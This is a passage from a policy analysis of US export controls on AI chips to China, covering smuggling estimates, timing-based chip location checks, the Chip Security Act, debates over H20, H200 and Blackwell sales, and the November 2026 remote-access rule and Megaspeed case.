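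As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and the biggest deals were probably never advertised, so the check supports the order of magnitude of their estimate at best. If the model is right, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

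In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for CSET, Tavenner cites a later and higher estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the CNAS median would leave more than 300,000 for 2025 alone, but the two figures come from different models, so the difference is an unreliable measure of the trend. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher in the interview, explained that court cases and journalism had exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. The true total would be twice the known one if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times if 90% is.

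Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, a remark that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, often cites. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

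### Why inspections miss so much

Grunewald and Fist describe one case in which a company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local shell company with its own website, then rented space in a data centre so that Nvidia's staff would find the chips there if they came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

BIS had little chance of catching the smuggling. It spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, across all goods and countries, and had one officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases exceeded that budget.

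They proposed several remedies that need no new technology. Owners would report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved abroad within three months. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, as they already do in American securities cases. Congress would raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, the amount the White House had requested. Reporting would help most with careless or honest resellers, since smugglers could lie in their reports. Their other main proposal was to have the chips provide evidence of their location.

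### What firmware can do and what needs new hardware

Fist had worked on this idea with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report of January 2024. It proposed on-chip mechanisms, security features that let someone check or limit how a chip is used. The most ambitious was an operating licence, a digital permit that a chip would need to run at full capacity. The permit would expire unless the issuer renewed it, and if a chip went missing, the issuer could refuse to renew its permit.

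Much of the necessary technology already existed for other purposes. Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and some video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Each Nvidia H100 has a unique secret key for proving its identity. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore suggested starting with firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and adding stronger hardware in later generations.

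A firmware update could add a location check or a simple version of the operating licence to chips already in use. That is enough if the owner wants to cooperate, or would lose a lot if caught cheating, but it protects much less against an owner willing to open the chip and attack it in a laboratory. Resisting such an attack takes tamper-resistant parts, which designers have to build in from the start.

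Fist returned to the subject in December 2024 with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a primer written with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri that covered location checks among other mechanisms. By June 2025, he and Grunewald were recommending location checks for immediate use. They pointed out that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of an export licence without a new law.

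### How a chip can prove where it is

The usual proposal relies on the time a message takes to travel:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

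Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most about 1,600 km, so the chip is about 800 km away at most. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

A quick reply is therefore evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because the connection might be bad. This suits export enforcement, where the owner only has to show that the chip is *not* in China. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest province of mainland China, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 8 milliseconds passes easily. The test is harder to pass near the border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

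IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares timing-based location checks with the alternatives. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals are unreliable inside data centres and easy to fake. Methods based on nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi are accurate to within a few hundred metres in cities, but are also easy to manipulate and usually require an antenna on the chip. Timing locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but it is much harder to fake and probably works without new hardware. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

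The same paper credits Heim with another use for the timings. If a chip's usual response time suddenly changes, someone may have moved it. A change in the network could have the same effect, so this would be a reason to investigate rather than proof.

A technically skilled smuggler might still interfere with the chip or its connection, and a chip that never goes online can't be timed. IAPS thought the timing check would still deter most smugglers, and that combining it with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone but a state. Researchers have also studied identifying a chip by its physical "fingerprint" instead of relying only on a stored key, but a 2026 test was small.

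Even a rough idea of where chips are would help BIS. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Fist told Reuters in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. If most owners could show that their chips were where they should be, officials could concentrate on the rest.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location. They looked at inspections in person, by post and by video, at inventory software, and at automatic methods such as GPS and timing. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

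They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect for its cost. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. This is a strong result for timing because it holds across a very wide range of assumptions, but it only compares the two methods. It can't show how many smugglers the checks would deter, which Feldgoise called unknowable, or whether BIS would have the staff to follow up the leads.

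Feldgoise and his colleagues recommended that BIS let companies use any method that met the four criteria. They considered timing the best available option, despite its serious limitations. They wanted inspections to supplement it, especially once a check had raised suspicion. In the Malaysian case, timing would have helped most after the inspectors left, when the chips would have either stopped replying or begun to reply too slowly.

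### Back doors and trust

Nvidia mainly objects that these features would make its chips less secure and its customers less willing to buy them. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a back door or "kill switch" in a chip would give hackers a way in. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials built-in access. The device failed after researchers found flaws in it.

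The worry about trust had some basis, because the prospect of a tracking law had already given Beijing an argument against buying American chips. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market, and had pointed to American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

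Supporters reply that a location check is not a back door. Grunewald and Fist stress that the check would reveal only a rough location, give the chip's designer no access to other data, and let the owner decide when to respond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it would need no kill switches or hardware changes. Reber himself distinguished back doors from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

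The reply is convincing as a description of the timing check, but less so as a promise about what would follow. The owner's choice is not very free if refusing means losing an export licence. The operating licence in *Secure, Governable Chips* could also stop a chip from working properly, and IAPS lists disabling or slowing chips in the wrong region among the possible uses of location data. A customer in Malaysia or the Gulf might reasonably ask whether Washington would stop at checking locations. A law that allowed location checks and explicitly ruled out remote shutdown would address much of this concern, but it would mean giving up the stronger tool.

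Some critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, and that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection matters little to a scheme that checks location only occasionally. The second is correct, because a location check can detect a chip that moves to China but can't identify who is renting one that stays outside China.

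Heim supports research on the technology but has his own reservations. In his March 2024 essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, he warned against relying on on-chip mechanisms before they were proven. New hardware features would reach only new chips, so much of the world's compute would lack them for years. A determined owner would also have physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. These objections apply mainly to operating licences and other hard limits. A location check that sometimes fails still produces leads. But if a government approves a sale because it trusts a chip's built-in limits, and the buyer then breaks them, the government can't get the chip back.

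### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Chips would have needed location verification within six months. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version on 15 May with co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

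The bill did not advance until March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March by a vote of 42 to 0, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*.

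The committee approved a more flexible version of the bill than the original. According to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by Congress's budget office, CBO, BIS would require security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The work would take ten extra staff and cost $12 million up to 2031. The flexibility makes the bill easier for industry to accept, but it could leave a large gap. If BIS accepted attestations alone, it would learn little new, because an attestation is a signed statement that the Malaysian shell company could easily have supplied. CSET's recommendation to allow any method that meets its four criteria would keep the flexibility without this weakness.

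Nvidia may privately view the technology more favourably than its trade association does. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when he discussed the safeguards with Nvidia, the company replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

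Nvidia has publicly offered only voluntary monitoring. In December 2025, it announced optional software that data-centre owners could install to monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the technology could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its replies. Nvidia now has a product called Fleet Intelligence, but has not publicly confirmed that the product could meet the bill's requirements. The optional software weakens the technical objection, because it shows that Nvidia can build at least part of such a system. It does little against smuggling by itself, because a smuggler has no reason to install it. A chip that doesn't report is suspicious only if nearly every honest owner takes part, which probably requires a licence condition or a law.

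Congress returned to the subject in November 2026, amid inquiries into Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would almost have to sign the defence bill because he wanted the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

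On 4 December, the House committees investigating Nvidia released the record of their interview with Huang, and their chairmen called for an export-control law before the end of the year, as EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported. The Chip Security Act had not become law by 5 December.

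## Chip sales to China and rented compute abroad (2025 to December 2026)

Smuggling matters less when Chinese companies can get good chips legally. In 2025 and 2026, they could buy whatever chips the Trump administration would license and rent better ones in other countries. The administration changed its mind about sales several times but did not act on renting until November 2026.

### The H20, and what counts as a lead

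Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just under the American limits on chip exports to China. The H20 was still on sale there on 8 April 2025, when a House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) called export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China matching the United States in AI. He said DeepSeek's most impressive advances were comparable to American models from about eight months earlier and relied on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder had said the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Fist also wanted the government to hire people who had worked on leading models, so that it would be prepared for the next Chinese release.

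The next day, the government told Nvidia in an "is-informed" letter that the H20 needed a licence. BIS can send such a letter to a company without writing a new rule. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* later called the ban "a big success" because the H20 was too good a chip to sell to China. But by July the administration had promised licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from their chip sales in China in return, according to Semafor.

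Heim thought that comparing each country's best models, the usual measure of the AI race, was a mistake. In a RAND commentary of May 2025, he expected Chinese developers to match the best American models that year, but argued that the United States would keep a large lead in total compute. A developer can match a model with one good training cluster, but it needs far more chips to serve that model to a huge number of users and to try out new methods. Figures cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) support his argument, showing that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models.

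Fist and Heim both supported controls, but a Chinese model as good as the best American one would be evidence against Fist's claim and not against Heim's. Heim's position is therefore hard to disprove without measuring each side's total compute, which Fist and Khan tried to do later in the year.

### What Blackwell and H200 sales would do to the American lead

In August 2025, Trump suggested selling China a weakened version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The likely candidate was the B30A, with half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. Georgia Adamson, Khan, Tao Burga and Fist advised against the sale in a report for IFP, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). They argued that halving a chip's performance achieves little when the buyer can connect twice as many chips. By their estimate, a training cluster of B30As would cost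 only about 20% more than an equally powerful one of B300s.

They then converted all AI chips into B300s and compared how much compute each country would gain in 2026. They assumed that:

- American firms would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s;
- companies in the United States would get 75% of the chips not sold to China, and companies in partner countries the rest;
- China would produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s itself, and add whatever it bought or smuggled.

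With no sales and no smuggling, the American lead is (0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000, or about 31 to 1. The other scenarios change how many American chips reach China.

| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio of new American to new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of American chips smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| B30A exports, with China buying 26% of Nvidia's planned output | About 4 |
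| The most aggressive exports of the B30A and similar chips from other American firms | China ahead by 1.1 to 1 |

The summary of the Institute for Progress report overstates the effect of legal sales by comparing a ratio of 31 with a ratio of 4. Much of that fall comes from assuming perfect enforcement only in the first case. If smugglers would take 4% of the chips anyway, approving the B30A still cuts the lead sharply, from almost 12 to about 4. The calculation also suggests that competition for scarce factory capacity matters little to the ratio, since in the smuggling scenarios it accounts only for the difference between 11.7 and 11.2.

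In early November, Trump ruled out selling China the most advanced chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). The question then became whether to sell the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, and almost six times as powerful as the H20. On 7 December, the same four researchers, including Khan and Burga, published a second report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to match American training clusters at about 50% extra cost.

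Their ratios depend on how American firms use their own chips. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at three times their 8-bit speed, which Hopper and Huawei chips cannot do. Without exports or smuggling, the lead would be 21 to 1 if American firms kept to 8 bits and 49 to 1 if they used 4 bits at scale. With unlimited H200 exports, it would fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 at 4 bits. (The summary of the Institute for Progress report gives 1.2 as the lowest figure.)

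The day after publication, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a seller's shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half its shipments of that chip to American users. Chinese buyers also had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The policy therefore limited sales, whereas IFP's lowest ratios assumed unlimited trade, but it did not set a fixed number of chips.

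### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of this total and Huawei's domestically made Ascend chips about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through proxies. For comparison, the campus Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents.

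If Grunewald and IFP count B300s in the same way, his central estimate gives American companies a lead of about 16 to 1 in new compute, with an interval from 9 to 1 to 34 to 1. He also expected much less smuggling than IFP, which assumed 4% of American production, or 276,000 B300-equivalents. The whole remainder in his estimate is about 48,000. Legal H200s may explain part of the difference by reducing demand for smuggled chips.

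His forecast depends mostly on the H200s. They account for about 192,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 490,000 H200s when the chips are compared at 8-bit speeds. His other sources add up to 128,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of his interval. In late February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. So nearly all the H200s in the forecast still had to arrive in the last ten months of the year. American licences give only an upper limit on how many China accepted.

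### The case for selling

In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the lost sales had gone to Chinese competitors with strong state support. He wanted China's many AI developers to keep writing software for American chips. Developers who have built their tools around Nvidia's software can't easily switch, so each sale makes further sales more likely.

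David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said a ban would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad. He argued that selling China an older or weaker Nvidia chip would deny Huawei that market without giving away the best technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that cutting China off from American chips would make it better at producing its own. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* gives two more arguments for exports, that they help make American technology the world standard and that the revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

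Another argument for sales is that they give the United States leverage, because China would have something to lose in a crisis if it depended on American compute instead of its own chips. This works only if Beijing lets the dependence develop. In autumn 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20, and in December Sacks himself said that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Huang's claim that China was only "nanoseconds behind" also weakens his argument, because if China is that close, American sales can't keep it dependent for long. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, disputes that China is so close in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

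Much of the disagreement is about timing. ICLE, a law and economics centre, cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI changes things sooner. People will accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 for a larger lead now if they expect AI to start building better AI within a few years, but not if they expect ordinary, gradual progress.

### Huawei's output and Rhodium's scenarios

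The Blackwell model uses the same figure for Chinese production in every scenario, so the IFP reports can't show whether sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking. Khan, Fist and their co-authors argue separately that Huawei sells every chip it can make, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. They also argue that Beijing would keep reserving part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington did.

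The production estimates they collected in October 2025 support the claim about supply. Five analysts put Huawei's 2025 output at between 40,000 and 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American production. Two forecasts for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000. Reports suggested that only 5% to 20% of the AI chips Huawei made were usable, against perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, was scarcer still. China's expected 2026 production was enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equal to only 55,000 B300s. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened.

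These were forecasts based mostly on estimates of factory capacity, not counts of chips. The bottleneck they describe may not last. The December report cites a forecast that China's SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Grunewald expected Chinese output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as the memory maker CXMT increased production. Huang's warning is about those later years, so low output in 2025 doesn't refute it.

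Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds looked further ahead in *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026. They compared compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. In one scenario, Trump makes deals with China and steers its demand for rented chips to the big American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and renting, and withdraws the H200 licences.

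| American lead in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is entirely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow quickly and deals keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. But strict enforcement would give the United States a much larger lead before then, 12 to 1 in 2027 compared with a peak of 7 to 1 under the deals. On these numbers, the case for selling has to rest on revenue, leverage or what happens after 2030. Rhodium Group thought the most likely outcome was an inconsistent mix of the two policies, partly because the administration feared Chinese retaliation.

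### The gap in the rules for rented chips

BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import Blackwell chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the largest cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance, TikTok's original owner, in Southeast Asia would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300 chips in 2026. That is more than three-quarters of what Grunewald expected China to acquire that year. He left rented chips out of his forecast because their ownership does not change.

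In her July 2025 report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan wanted security conditions for American-backed data centres abroad. Those conditions matter here because a data centre can keep every chip in the right country and still do most of its work for Chinese customers.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the text of an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A data-centre operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. One that was already serving them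 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At 34% utilisation, that many H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, fewer than DeepSeek used to train V3.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

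Several points remain open, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027:

- **Splitting:** The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a finished model.
- **Recommender systems:** Commercial systems that choose videos or products for users are exempt. They run on the same chips as language models, so an operator has to know what its customer is doing with them.
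- **Past deals:** Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge.
- **Licensing:** Officials will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case. Khan warned in 2021 that officers working this way tend to approve.

### Which earlier proposals the rule resembles

Khan had asked in 2021 for checks on large purchases of cloud computing. The duty to identify a customer's ultimate owner resembles the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. The threshold measures computing capacity rather than total use over time, as Heim, Fist and Egan suggested in 2024.

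The rule is stricter than Egan and Heim's scheme in two ways. Their starting threshold was roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, far more than 760 H100s can supply in three months. They also favoured reporting risky customers over cutting off Chinese customers in general, whereas the rule requires a licence to supply large amounts of compute to any Chinese company, unless an exemption applies. But the rule does little to show the government what American developers are training, which was half the purpose of their scheme.

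The resemblance doesn't show that any of the five influenced the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and mentions no outside adviser. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

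### The Megaspeed case

The rule came out during an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities suspect of passing Nvidia chips to buyers in China. The authorities opened the investigation in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month.

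BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Exporters now need a licence to send the companies anything under US export controls, and applications face a presumption of denial. The American and Singaporean investigations were still open when Liang described the listing in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

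If chips in the Megaspeed case physically went to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company with a Singapore address, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, because since 2023 the rules have covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. If it was a genuine Singaporean company renting chips to Chinese customers, the rules before November 2026 generally allowed it. Location checks would help only with smuggling.

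In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire cites *The New York Times* to explain why Megaspeed's ownership is under suspicion. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean company took it over and about three weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, with Alibaba as its main customer.

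According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no number. He said he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time and could not answer for the buyers his customers chose.

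Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. McGuire suggests that one supplier may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. American rules still let companies sell AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States without a licence. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that the administration might tighten controls further if chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

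McGuire expected Congress to act before the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools the country can still buy. Khan, Fist and their co-authors had asked for that ban in their Blackwell report, and it is close to what Khan proposed in 2021.
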